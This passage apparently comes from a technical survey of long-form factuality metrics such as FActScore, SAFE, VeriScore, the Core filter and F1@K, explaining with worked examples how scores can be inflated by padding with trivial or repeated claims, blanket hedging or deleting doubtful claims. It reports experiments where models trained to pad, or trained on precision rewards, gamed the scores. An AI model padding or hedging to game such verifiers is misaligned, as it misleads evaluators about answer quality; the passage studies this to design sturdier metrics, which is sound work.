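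Chen and colleagues also showed that the guarantee can fail when the calibration answers don't resemble the new ones. When they calibrated on claims by GPT-4 and tested on claims by a small open model, factuality fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing some of the true claims with plausible falsehoods had a similar effect. Calibrating on answers with the same share of falsehoods brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty.

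### Replacing claims instead of deleting them

Deleting a doubtful birth year also deletes the decade, which the writer may know. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) therefore have the model replace doubtful claims with less specific ones. The model rates its confidence in each claim. If a claim falls below a threshold, the model writes less and less specific versions and keeps the most specific one that clears the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. With a threshold of 75%, Holt's biographer would write "born in the 1950s". At 90%, he would write "born in the 20th century", so a strict threshold can still produce trivial claims.

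To see how much content survives, Goren and colleagues estimate how many entities each claim fits. If E is the number of all entities of the same type and E_c the number that fit claim c, its information is

I(c) = 1 − log(E_c) / log(E)

A claim's score is its number of bits, calculated as in the Holt example, divided by the largest possible number of bits. Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28 and "is a person" 0. On the same scale, Holt's birth year scores 1, the decade 0.5 and the century 0.

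They then compared the share of remaining claims that were unsupported after replacement and after deletion, with both keeping the same amount of information. Averaged over the range of information kept, replacement reduced this share by 21% relative to deletion on FActScore's biographies and by 13% on questions from LongFact. With GPT-5.2, the reduction on biographies was 36%. Asking the model to revise its whole answer and soften uncertain claims worked less well in nearly all cases.

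These results depend on how information is measured. Wikidata's coverage is uneven, and the number of people who fit a claim doesn't show whether anyone wanted to know it. But human and model judges generally preferred the softened answers to the originals, which suggests that readers accept somewhat less detail if there are fewer errors.

Softening or deleting claims can raise a claim-level score considerably without any new knowledge. To prepare training data, *Only Say What You Know* had GPT-5 rewrite answers to remove or soften unreliable content. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the average VeriScore factuality score rose from 67.79% to 79.80%. Part of this gain was built in, because VeriScore was also used to identify the unreliable content. The rewriting added almost no information, as 96% of the new answers contained only information from the original answer and its reasoning. Readers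 benefit if the removed content was wrong, but the score alone doesn't show how much correct content was removed with it.

### Telling honest doubt from inflation

An honest writer hedges according to what they know, for example by adding "possibly" to a doubtful date but not to a well-documented one. A writer who hedges to inflate the score does so equally on every claim, or wherever the verifier might object. To tell the two apart, we need to know how confident a sentence sounds and how often sentences that sound that confident are right.

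People can judge how confident a sentence sounds reasonably well. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five annotators rated the confidence of sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" got ratings between 45 and 65, and a sentence beginning with "I'm positive" got 85 to 95. Models can do this too. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick put common hedges in a sensible order. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) averages the ratings of several models and tells them to ignore what they know about the facts, so that a sentence isn't rated as more confident just because it is true.

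With such ratings, we can penalize each claim by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. Say a plain statement counts as 100% confident and "might" as 55%:

| Claim | Chance of being right | Penalty if stated plainly | Penalty with "might" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt was born in 1952 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
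| A well-documented fact | 90% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Holt was born in the 20th century | 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The same word improves the score when the doubt is real and lowers it when it isn't, so hedging every claim doesn't help a model that is usually right. But the claim about the century gets the smallest penalty. Measuring confidence penalizes unnecessary hedging but not trivial claims, so it has to be combined with a measure of how informative the claims are.

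Silence also needs its own measure. *MetaFaith* (2025) examines whether hedges match a model's confidence. It has a model rate how decisive each statement sounds, and its instructions give the top rating to answers that avoid the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses nearly the same instructions without this rule. With either version, one would also have to count how many questions got an answer and check whether each answer was sufficient.

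Coarse claims are the hardest to judge from the text alone. "Holt was born in the 1950s" is honest if the biographer isn't sure of the year, but evasive if he knows it. With a model, we can at least ask for the year directly, several times. If it keeps giving the correct one, it could have given the year instead of the decade.

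## Can duplicates be removed and uninformative claims discounted?

A program can try to remove trivial and repeated claims before they reach the verifier. Spotting these claims is easier than telling whether a biographer who writes "the 1950s" knows the exact year. Jiang and colleagues built a filter called Core that takes the extractor's list and removes repeats and claims that apply to almost anyone. The score is then the share of the remaining claims that the evidence supports. Core only needs a list of claims, so it works with FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore.

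### Choosing which claims to keep

Core uses entailment to find duplicates. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Solheim was a Norwegian botanist" entails "Solheim was a botanist", but not the other way round. Paraphrases entail each other. Small language models trained to detect entailment label a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither.

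Core then solves an integer programme, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each claim i has a weight wᵢ and a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if it drops it. Core chooses the values that

maximize Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to two rules:

xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i

Σ aᵢxᵢ ≤ 0

The first rule prevents Core from keeping both a claim and anything that follows from it. The second limits how many of the extractor's mistakes Core can keep. A claim is faithful if the sentence it came from entails it, and the user sets f, the minimum share of kept claims that must be faithful. The number aᵢ is f − 1 for a faithful claim and f for an unfaithful one. If f is 0.8, each faithful claim contributes −0.2 to the sum and each unfaithful one contributes +0.8, so Core must keep at least four faithful claims for every unfaithful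 one.

For example, Core can keep only one of SAFE's four claims about Longwood House, because the strongest entails the rest. If it keeps the strongest, which the evidence doesn't support, adding the sentence to the answer with 12 of 20 claims supported lowers the score from 60% to 57.1%. Counting all four claims would raise it to 62.5%.

Whether Core keeps the strongest claim depends on the weights. If all claims weigh the same, Core keeps as many as it can. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the astronaut Michael Collins. An extractor might produce the claims that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, that he was the Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot. Each claim entails the next, so Core can keep only one, and with equal weights it may keep the last instead of the first.

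### Weighting claims by how surprising they are

Core therefore gives more weight to claims that one wouldn't expect. The weight of a claim c is

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

where H is a list of "bleached" claims, which should be true of anyone in the domain. A claim with a probability of 1 has a weight of zero, and less probable claims weigh more. The first version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues derives this from mutual information, a measure of how much one statement tells us about another. How much a claim tells us about itself is log[P/(P × P)], which equals −log P.

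The nine entries on the list for biographies state that the subject is a person, breathes, exists, is a name, is unique, is famous, has some abilities, is a star, and is known to somebody. But most people are not famous or stars. If an answer wrongly calls an obscure botanist famous, Core will probably discard the claim instead of counting it as an error.

The probabilities come from a version of the language model RoBERTa that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned to estimate how likely one sentence is given another. They decided against counting words in a large collection of texts, partly because people rarely write down obvious facts, such as that a person breathes. The model works best on short sentences, so Core compares the claim with each bleached claim separately and uses the lowest weight. Suppose "she won an award" has a probability of 5% given that she is a person and 30% given that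 she is famous. The two weights are −ln 0.05 = 3.0 and −ln 0.3 = 1.2, so Core uses 1.2.

A low weight alone wouldn't remove a trivial claim, because Core would keep any positively weighted claim that didn't conflict with another. Core therefore subtracts a small number ε from every weight. A second model also checks whether any bleached claim entails the claim being weighted. If one does, a cap reduces the claim's weight to −ε, so keeping it would lower the total.

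The formula for the cap in the paper does the reverse of this. It reads

min(w(c), −log(1 − I)) − ε

where I is 1 if a bleached claim entails c and 0 otherwise. For "Solheim was a person", I is 1, the second term is infinite, and the claim keeps its original weight minus ε. For "Solheim published a flora", I is 0, the second term is zero, and Core would drop the claim. Replacing 1 − I with I gives the behaviour that the text describes. This is probably a misprint, since Core did remove a lot of trivia in the experiments.

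An optional factor multiplies the weight by 1 if the claim's sentence is relevant to the question and by 0 if it isn't. Jiang and colleagues report using it in the first version of the paper, but in the published version they only mention it as a possible adjustment.

The software that Jiang and colleagues released weights all claims equally by default, so running it with the default settings removes duplicates but not necessarily trivial claims. The example code for the surprise weights also lacks commas between most of the bleached claims, so Python would join eight of the nine into one string.

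### A footballer and a coin

Luc Marchand is an imaginary footballer. An extractor finds five claims in his biography, four of which are true:

| Claim | Probability | Weight | Supported | Core keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchand is a person | – | −ε (capped) | yes | no |
| Marchand is a French footballer | 0.05 | 3.0 | yes | yes |
| Marchand is a footballer | 0.2 | 1.6 | yes | no |
| Marchand plays football | 0.2 | 1.6 | yes | no |
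| Marchand won the league in 2011 | 0.02 | 3.9 | no | yes |

Without Core, factual precision is 4/5, or 80%. Core can keep only one of the three claims about Marchand being a footballer, because the first entails the other two and those two entail each other. It keeps the claim that he is a French footballer, because that claim and the league title have a combined weight of 6.9, compared with 5.5 if either of the others is kept instead. One of the two remaining claims is true, so the score falls to 50%. Ten more paraphrases of "plays football" would raise the score without Core to 93% (14 of 15) but leave the score with Core at 50%.

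The weights affect only which claims Core keeps. Core's algorithm and the software released by Jiang and colleagues both return a list of claims without weights, and the metric counts each claim equally. If the score also used the weights, Marchand's biography would get 3.0/6.9, or 43%, because the false claim is the more surprising one.

Choosing the greatest total weight can also defeat a writer who lists every possible outcome. Jiang and colleagues use a coin toss as their example. The extractor finds three claims, that the coin lands heads, that it lands tails, and that it lands heads and tails. The third entails the other two, so Core must choose between it and the pair. It prefers the combined claim whenever

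P(combined) < P(first) × P(second)

because its weight is then greater than the other two weights together. Landing both ways is practically impossible, so its weight is enormous, while heads and tails weigh only 0.7 each. Core keeps the impossible claim, the verifier rejects it, and the score is 0.

This works only if the extractor produces the combined claim. From "The coin lands heads. The coin also lands tails", it may well produce only the two separate claims. These contradict each other, but neither entails the other, so Core keeps both and the score is 50%, the same as without the filter.

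### Padded answers with Core

Jiang and colleagues also applied Core in their mixing experiment, in which padding had lifted falsified biographies above the clean ones. With Core, the clean biographies scored 49.6% and the falsified ones stayed well below that:

| Sentences added | Uninformative, with Core | Repetitive, with Core |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 42.1% | 42.2% |
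| 6 | 42.1% | 42.7% |
| 8 | 41.9% | 43.1% |
| 10 | 42.2% | 43.0% |

Adding ten uninformative sentences raised the score by 1.2 points with Core and 9.3 points without it. Adding repetitive sentences raised it by 2.0 points with Core and 8.5 without. Before any padding, Core also widened the gap between clean and falsified biographies from 6.3 to 8.6 points. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when they padded texts about culture and entertainment.

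The next table shows the scores with Core for the models trained to pad and for Mistral's normal answers. "Normal, without Core" repeats the unfiltered score for comparison.

| Domain and metric | Normal, without Core | Mistral, normal | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
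| Biographies, FActScore with finer splitting | 53.9% | 48.3% | 43.6% | 26.0% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% | 79.7% | 40.4% | 26.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% | 78.3% | 53.7% | 32.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

With the filter, padding no longer raises the score in any row of the table. The FActScore of GPT-2's uninformative biographies falls from 82.2% to less than 1%. Jiang and colleagues report a similar trend with VeriScore, so the filter is still useful when claims are extracted more carefully.

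Two rows are less reassuring. With finer splitting, uninformative biographies score within five points of normal ones, so the filter's success depends partly on the extractor. In medicine, Core lowers the scores of normal answers by 12 points, although nobody had padded them on purpose. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this drop. The medical answers may have contained more repetition, or Core may have removed useful claims.

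The lowest scores, such as 0.7%, probably arise because Core removed every claim from most of these biographies and the average counts an empty list as zero. Over 99% of the remaining claims can hardly have been false, since most of GPT-2's platitudes are true. Conformal filters, by contrast, count an empty list as correct.

The low scores for repetitive text are harder to explain. If a biography states one true fact twenty times, removing the copies leaves one true claim, which scores 100%. Removing duplicates alone therefore can't explain why Mistral's repetitive biographies fell from 78.0% to 21.9%. The cap or the relevance factor may have removed the last copy too. Core may also have kept the most specific of several near-paraphrases, which is the most likely to be wrong. The main comparison switches all parts of Core on or off together, so we can't tell which parts lowered the scores.

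### How strong is the evidence for Core?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Core's score falls when a text consists of padding and stays low when padding is added to errors. They didn't compare the scores with human judgments, arguing that people find it hard to label factual precision consistently and that showing them a model's list of claims biases their labels. Their test is a sensible first one, but it doesn't show whether Core ranks ordinary answers better than the unfiltered metric does.

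The test was also easy for the filter. The examples that taught the models to write uninformative text contain almost the same statements as the list of bleached claims. The models learned to raise the unfiltered score and had no opportunity to learn how to get around Core. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core may not stop every form of gaming.

Trivia about footballers, rather than about people in general, could get around Core. "Marchand has worn football boots" is true of any footballer, but it is surprising if we know only that he is a person, so it gets a substantial weight. Core would drop it only if the entailment model judged that it follows from "Marchand is a French footballer". If three such claims were kept and passed, his score would rise from 1/2 to 4/5. Adding "Marchand is a footballer" to the bleached claims would help, but someone would have to choose a suitable list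 for every profession.

Several steps rely on the entailment model. If it fails to detect that a French footballer plays football, and treats that claim as separate from the league title, the paraphrase is counted and Marchand's score rises to 2/3. The opposite error deletes a separate fact. Jiang and colleagues ran Core with three entailment models on Mistral's ordinary biographies. The scores for individual biographies correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, which suggests that the choice of model makes little difference on normal text. But judging by their names, all three models were trained on largely the same datasets, so they may make the same mistakes. They could also make more mistakes on padded text.

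### Surprise and usefulness

Core gives more weight to more surprising claims, so the colour of a botanist's front door gets more weight than her profession. This usually does little harm, because the weights only matter when claims conflict. But the claims Core keeps all count equally, so a writer who knows many odd details can still use them as padding. The relevance factor could catch some of these details, though it judges whole sentences.

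Preferring surprising claims does more damage when a sentence is partly right. Suppose an answer says that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1968, one year too early. If the extractor again produces a chain of four claims, three are true and the unfiltered score is 75%. Core keeps only the most specific claim, which is false, so the score is zero. This partly undoes the benefit of splitting sentences into claims. Core would keep the true parts if the extractor had split the sentence into claims that don't entail each other.

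Core can also discourage honest hedging. If Karen Holt's biographer writes "Holt was born in the 1950s, possibly in 1952", an extractor that drops the hedge will produce one claim about the decade and another about the year. Core keeps only the year, because it entails the decade, and the year passes 40% of the time. The decade alone would have passed 80% of the time. "Born in the 20th century" would do better still, because no bleached claim entails it and it counts as much as an exact date. Core removes claims that are true of nearly everyone, but it doesn't reward an answer for being specific.

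### When few claims remain

A score based on two claims can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 60% chance of passing, independently of the others. The score then has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points with 20 claims and 35 points with two. Averaging over the 112 test biographies reduces these to about one and three points, which is precise enough to compare very different models. But a two-claim score for a single answer is too noisy for choosing the best of ten answers. The unfiltered score is also less precise than it looks, because twenty copies of one fact are all right or all wrong together.

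The paper's own example, Adil Rami, shows how much can depend on a single choice. The extractor produced nine claims about him, and Core kept four:

- he is a professional
- he is a football player
- he is a center-forward
- he is a member of a football squad

Three of the four claims have support, so the score falls from 89% to 75%. In the diagram, "is a professional football player" is as informative as the first two claims together. If Core had kept it instead of those two, the score would have been 2/3, or 67%. A center-forward in football is also a football player, so even this short list contains some repetition.

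Core can also change scores substantially on ordinary text. Jiang and colleagues describe an answer about North Sentinel Island in which Mistral repeated itself unprompted, and applying Core changed the factual precision by more than 80%. They see this as evidence that extractors add repetition and trivia to normal answers. FActScore, for example, encourages its extractor to break a sentence into weaker and weaker claims. Their interpretation is plausible, but without human labels we can't tell whether the score with or without Core is closer to the truth. They also tried Core on a text about the University of Cambridge that other researchers had used to illustrate repetition, and found that its selection closely matched a manual one.

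Reporting the number of remaining claims next to the score would make both problems visible. Readers could then tell a biography with one correct claim from one with thirty.

### Simpler ways to remove duplicates

Several recent projects remove duplicates without an integer programme, usually by prompting a language model. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, prompts the model to find claims anywhere in a report that convey the same fact and to keep one of them. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to select the largest set of non-redundant claims from each sentence. This removes overlaps that the extractor created, but it can't detect a fact that the writer repeats in a later sentence. *DailyReport* can detect such repetition because its claim lists cover the whole text.

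Prompts can also spell out what to do in difficult cases. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) applies such rules to facts from patient records, not to the scoring of answers. It treats "Patient has hypertension" and "History of high blood pressure" as the same fact, and "Admitted to hospital" as redundant if another entry gives the date. It keeps admissions on different dates and facts that contradict each other. A good entailment model should make the same distinctions, but a written rule is easier to inspect and change. A language model may apply the rule inconsistently, though, whereas Core applies its rule to every entailed pair that its entailment model identifies.

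*TriQua* (2026) represents each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, with qualifiers where necessary, and counts repeated claims once. Unlike Core, it was compared with a human reference, the annotations of 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore data. Counting repeated claims once brought the number of claims closer to the annotators' number, which is useful evidence that the method removes surplus copies. But the reference score is the share of supported claims in ordinary biographies, so matching it doesn't show that the metric resists deliberate padding.

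*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) computes FActScore in the usual way and studies repetition separately, using a second algorithm to group repeated claims. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead instructs the extractor to minimize redundancy, and it considers importance when measuring recall.

The duplicate rules in these prompts don't give trivial claims less credit. "Solheim was a person" is removed if the model treats it as part of a fuller claim, such as "Solheim was a Norwegian botanist", but otherwise it counts in full. None of these filters lowers the score of a biography that contains only the fuller claim.

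## Does adding recall at a target number of claims stop padding?

Min and colleagues warned that a model can get a higher FActScore by giving fewer facts, and they left measuring recall to future work. Their software does penalize very short answers. SAFE and VeriScore combine precision with recall, measured against a target number of supported claims. The penalty and the target both lower the scores of short answers, but they also increase the reward for padding until the answer is long enough.

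### FActScore's length penalty

The formula for FActScore has no term for length, but the code that Min (2023) released multiplies each answer's precision by

penalty = 1 if T > γ, and exp(1 − γ/T) otherwise

where T is the number of claims and γ is 10 unless the user changes it. This is BLEU's brevity penalty with γ in place of the length of the reference. An answer with one claim keeps about 0.01% of its score, an answer with five claims keeps 37%, and an answer with ten or more keeps all of it.

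The score for the Solheim biography, which has six of eight claims supported, falls from 75% to 58.4%. Deleting the two unsupported claims now lowers the score to 51.3% instead of raising it to 100%. This removes the incentive to drop doubtful claims, but it also lowers the score when a writer removes an error such as a wrong graduation date.

The penalty increases the gain from padding. The biography scores 58.4% with six supported claims out of eight. Adding "Solheim was a person" and "Solheim was a scientist" raises that to 80%, a gain of 22 points, compared with five without the penalty. The penalty depends on the total number of claims, whether or not they are supported, so adding two invented claims instead would still raise the score slightly, to 60%.

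On the package's web page, Min and colleagues say that ten claims are roughly two sentences and that the penalty usually doesn't change the ranking of systems. They list results for 12 models, and the lowest average is 16.6 claims per answer. So the penalty affects very short answers and little else. An answer with one true claim scores almost zero, but the code leaves an answer out of the average if the extractor finds no claims in it, so a model isn't penalized for giving no facts at all.

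### How F1@K works

Song and colleagues took F1@K from SAFE and made it the final score in VeriScore. For an answer with T claims, of which S have support, and a target of K supported claims, they compute

P = S/T

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the smaller of the two, so an answer needs both to score well. A refusal has no supported claims and scores zero. (The paper's formula for S also divides by the number of claims. Taken literally, that would limit recall to 1/K, but the text calls S the number of supported claims, so the division is presumably a slip.)

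Substituting P and R gives a form that is easier to work with:

F1@K = 2S/(T + K) if S ≤ K

F1@K = 2S/(T + S) if S ≥ K

With a target of 20, the answer that had 12 of its 20 claims supported scores as follows:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single true claim, for comparison | 1 of 1 | 100% | 5% | 0.10 |
| The original answer | 12 of 20 | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
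| The eight unsupported claims deleted | 12 of 12 | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Eight trivial claims added | 20 of 28 | 71% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Forty trivial claims added | 52 of 60 | 87% | 100% | 0.93 |

Extremely short answers no longer score well, but adding eight platitudes to the answer still raises its score more than removing its eight errors. The eight trivial claims raise precision by 11 points and F1@20 by 23, because each one improves precision and also counts toward the target. Once the answer has 20 supported claims, recall is complete, and more trivial claims raise F1@20 only by improving precision. The next 32 add less than ten points in total.

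Another way to see this is to ask how likely a claim must be to pass before adding it raises the score. Precision rises only if the claim's chance q is greater than P. Below the target, adding one claim changes F1@K on average from 2S/(T + K) to 2(S + q)/(T + K + 1), which is higher whenever

q > F1@K / 2

This lowers the bar from 60% to 30% for the answer at 0.60. Listing three possible graduation years for Solheim, one of them right, would lower this answer's precision but raise its F1@20 from 0.600 to 0.605.

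The same rule applies to the birth date of Karen Holt, the composer. Her biographer gives the year a 40% chance of being right, the decade 80% and the century 100%. Adding the year to the 60% answer raises the expected F1@20 from 0.600 to 0.605, while adding the decade raises it to 0.624 and the century to 0.634. Omitting the date therefore scores lowest under F1@20, although it scored higher than giving the year under precision. Giving the century scores highest under both metrics.

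F1@K also weakens the incentive to delete claims. Dropping five claims that each had a 40% chance of passing raised the expected precision of the same answer from 60% to 66.7%. It lowers the F1@20 to 0.57, because the two true claims lost with the three false ones counted toward the target. Below the target, deleting claims raises the score only if they pass at a rate less than half the current score.

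### Above the target

Once an answer has K supported claims, F1@K equals 2P/(P + 1), so it depends only on precision, P. With a target of 20, an answer with 60 of 80 claims supported scores 0.86. Cutting it to 22 claims, 20 of them supported, raises the score to 0.95, even though this removes 40 supported claims.

*Only Say What You Know* shows that F1@K penalizes models for withholding too much but still allows short answers to score well. Training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to abstain when it was likely to be wrong cut its average F1@K over five benchmarks from 65.6 to 30.2. The paper's own method, which teaches a model to leave out or tone down unreliable content, raised the average to 70.6 and made answers 63% shorter in tokens, the word fragments that models produce. For two other sizes of the model, answers were 56% and 61% shorter, and scores also rose.

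So F1@K doesn't reward length itself. The original answers may have had more than K supported claims, or the new ones may have made the same claims in fewer words. The paper calls the capped recall "helpfulness", but that name overstates what it measures, because eight paraphrases of Solheim's profession can raise it.

### Where K comes from

According to *HalluLens* (2025), LongFact bases recall on the lengths that people prefer. Song and colleagues instead set K to the median number of claims that VeriScore extracts from all the answers in a domain. They compared 16 models on 50 prompts per domain, and the medians were:

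| Domain | K |
|---|---|
| LongFact questions | 32 |
| Biographies | 26 |
| Continuations of passages from recent nonfiction books | 24 |
| Questions from the Reddit forum ELI5 | 21 |
| Questions from the Reddit forum AskHistorians | 21 |
| Prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT | 11 |

K is the median number of claims extracted per answer, including unsupported ones, but only supported claims count toward recall. A biography with K claims and 60% precision therefore gets 60% recall. An answer with fewer than K claims can't get full recall even if every claim is supported, and this applies to about half the answers.

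A median also depends on which models are in the comparison. If one model gives 12 claims, all true, and another gives 40, of which 24 are true, they tie at 0.75 when K is 20. If the other models in the study are terse and K is 12, the short answer wins by 1.00 to 0.75. If they are long-winded and K is 40, the long answer wins by 0.60 to 0.46. The median protects against a single verbose model, but if most models pad, K rises and a model that doesn't pad loses recall.

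Changing the extractor causes a similar problem. An extractor that splits every claim in two turns 12 supported claims out of 20 into 24 out of 40. Precision stays the same, but F1@20 rises from 0.60 to 0.75 unless K also doubles. F1@K scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same extractor and the same values of K.

An old K can also become too low as newer models write more. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports the number of supported claims per answer for several models, using VeriScore's original extractor. On LongFact questions, Meta's small Llama 3.1 averaged 36.8 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 43.1. Both averages exceed the 2024 target of 32, so many answers would have complete recall, and their scores would mostly reflect precision. On biographies, the averages were 10.3 and 24.0, below the target of 26, so additional claims would still raise recall.

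Using one K per domain also doesn't account for how many claims each question needs. If someone asks only when Solheim died, the best answer may contain a single claim, which would score 0.07 at the biography target of 26. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. They mention FreshQA, where most questions need only short answers and a concise model loses to competitors that add background information.

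The effect can be large on ordinary prompts too. Song and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One averaged 16.0 sentences per answer and scored 56.0, while the other averaged 8.6 sentences and scored 43.5. They attribute the difference to the lower recall of the shorter answers. They doubt that longer answers are always better, since Min and colleagues had found that claims late in an answer are less accurate. A model that runs out of reliable facts before it reaches K claims can guess or pad, and padding is less likely to produce errors.

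### Reporting the number of supported claims

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Xilun Chen and colleagues reject this kind of recall. They call K "semi-arbitrary" because the median length of some models' answers doesn't show how many claims a full answer should have, which seems right. Their other objection, that recall can exceed 1, doesn't apply to the formula in the VeriScore paper, which caps recall at 1. Without the cap, the padded answer, with 52 of its 60 claims supported, would have a recall of 2.6 at K = 20 and an F1 of 1.3.

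Their practice of reporting the number of supported claims next to precision avoids choosing a target and keeps two facts about an answer apart that F1@K merges. It also improves on counting all claims, as the results on Min and colleagues' web page show. That page describes the total number of claims as an indicator of "factual recall". Multiplying the average number of claims by the FActScore gives a rough count of supported and unsupported ones:

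| Model | Claims per answer | FActScore | Supported, roughly | Unsupported, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.8 | 73.1% | 44 | 16 |
| ChatGPT | 37.0 | 71.6% | 26 | 11 |
| Oasst Pythia 12B | 39.7 | 25.1% | 10 | 30 |
| Alpaca 65B | 17.1 | 55.6% | 10 | 8 |

Pythia, an early open model, made slightly more claims than ChatGPT, but fewer than half as many supported ones. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had almost equal precision, though GPT-4 made far more supported claims and also more unsupported ones.

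Padding raises both precision and the number of supported claims, so reporting them together doesn't expose it. Xilun Chen and colleagues trained one model to maximise precision and another on precision plus a small reward for the number of supported claims. The second model had higher precision (74.5% against 69.7%) and more supported claims per answer (38.3 against 30.0), but a judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's in only 36.9% of comparisons, against 43.5% for the first. The researchers found that general statements less relevant to the question had inflated the second model's precision and number of supported claims.

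F1@K would have failed in the same way. If one answer has higher precision and more supported claims than another, it gets a higher F1@K at every K. Changing K can't fix this, because trivial claims raise both precision and the number of supported claims.

The number of unsupported claims is more informative here. It was 10.1 per answer for the first model and 10.5 for the second, so the second model's higher precision came from more supported claims, not fewer unsupported ones. Adding true trivia can't lower this number, but leaving things out can, so it should be reported with the number of supported claims. Even together, the two counts can't distinguish eight platitudes from eight useful facts.

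Counting only the claims that remain after a filter such as Core would help more. If the filter removed the eight trivial claims from the padded answer, its F1@20 would fall from 0.83 back to 0.60. But filters also remove claims from ordinary answers, so K would have to be set using filtered lists too.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI has reported a count of this kind. In a chart for the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the number of correct claims per answer appears beside two error rates. The last column below is calculated from the others, on the assumption that the share of incorrect claims refers to all claims pooled together:

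| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

Adding more true claims can't explain GPT-5's lower error rates. To cut its error rate from 12.7% to 4.5% by padding alone, o3 would have had to add about 16 true claims to each answer, but GPT-5 thinking made slightly fewer correct claims than o3.

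Omission is harder to rule out. GPT-5 main made about 0.9 fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o and 0.4 fewer incorrect ones. A model could get this result by dropping some of its less certain claims. GPT-5 thinking made about 0.5 fewer correct claims than o3 and 0.8 fewer incorrect ones, so omission could explain the difference only if the dropped claims were wrong more often than right. More knowledge or vaguer wording would produce the same pattern. The numbers are also rough, because OpenAI found that its automatic grader and human checkers agreed on only 75% of claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did.

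For the LongFact and FActScore prompts, OpenAI charted only error rates, in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. According to the system card, GPT-5 thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 on these prompts. Padding can produce such a ratio even when both rates are low. But a five-fold reduction would take five times as many claims, which would be obvious if the claims were counted.

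A later comparison shows why the number of correct claims is useful. Aigazine, a news site, summarised the system card for GPT-5.2 and included error rates for GPT-5 thinking. It reported that 1.1% of the older model's claims were incorrect and that 7.3% of its answers contained a major error. The first rate is about a quarter of the one in the original card, and the second is about 1.5 times as high. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI presumably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims. Longer claim lists could lower the first rate and raise the second, because each error would make up a smaller share of the claims while each answer would have more chances to contain one. The summary doesn't give the number of correct claims, which would settle this.

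Short questions make it easier to see when a model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 thinking mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Because each model's shares add up to 100%, readers can see that the newer model avoided many errors by declining, while still giving almost as many correct answers. In a later addendum to the GPT-5 system card about sensitive conversations, OpenAI measured hallucination only with SimpleQA.

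An open question has no fixed number of facts that an answer should include, so the number of correct claims is the nearest substitute for recall. Readers can use this count to spot a model that adds dozens of platitudes if they know how many claims its predecessor made. But the count stays the same when a model replaces "Solheim graduated in 1896" with "Solheim studied plants", because each is one correct claim. Only someone who expected a graduation date would notice that it was missing.

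## Can a score check that the important facts are there?

To notice that a biography lacks a graduation date, a program needs a list of facts that the biography should contain. It can then look for each listed fact in the answer. If every fact has a weight for how much it matters, then

weighted recall = weight of the listed facts that the answer contains / weight of the whole list

"Solheim was a person" earns little or nothing because it is either missing from the list or has a low weight. We can also weight precision by dividing the total weight of the supported claims by the total weight of all claims in the answer. These weights measure how much a claim matters, while Core's weights measure how surprising it is.

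### Lists made by people

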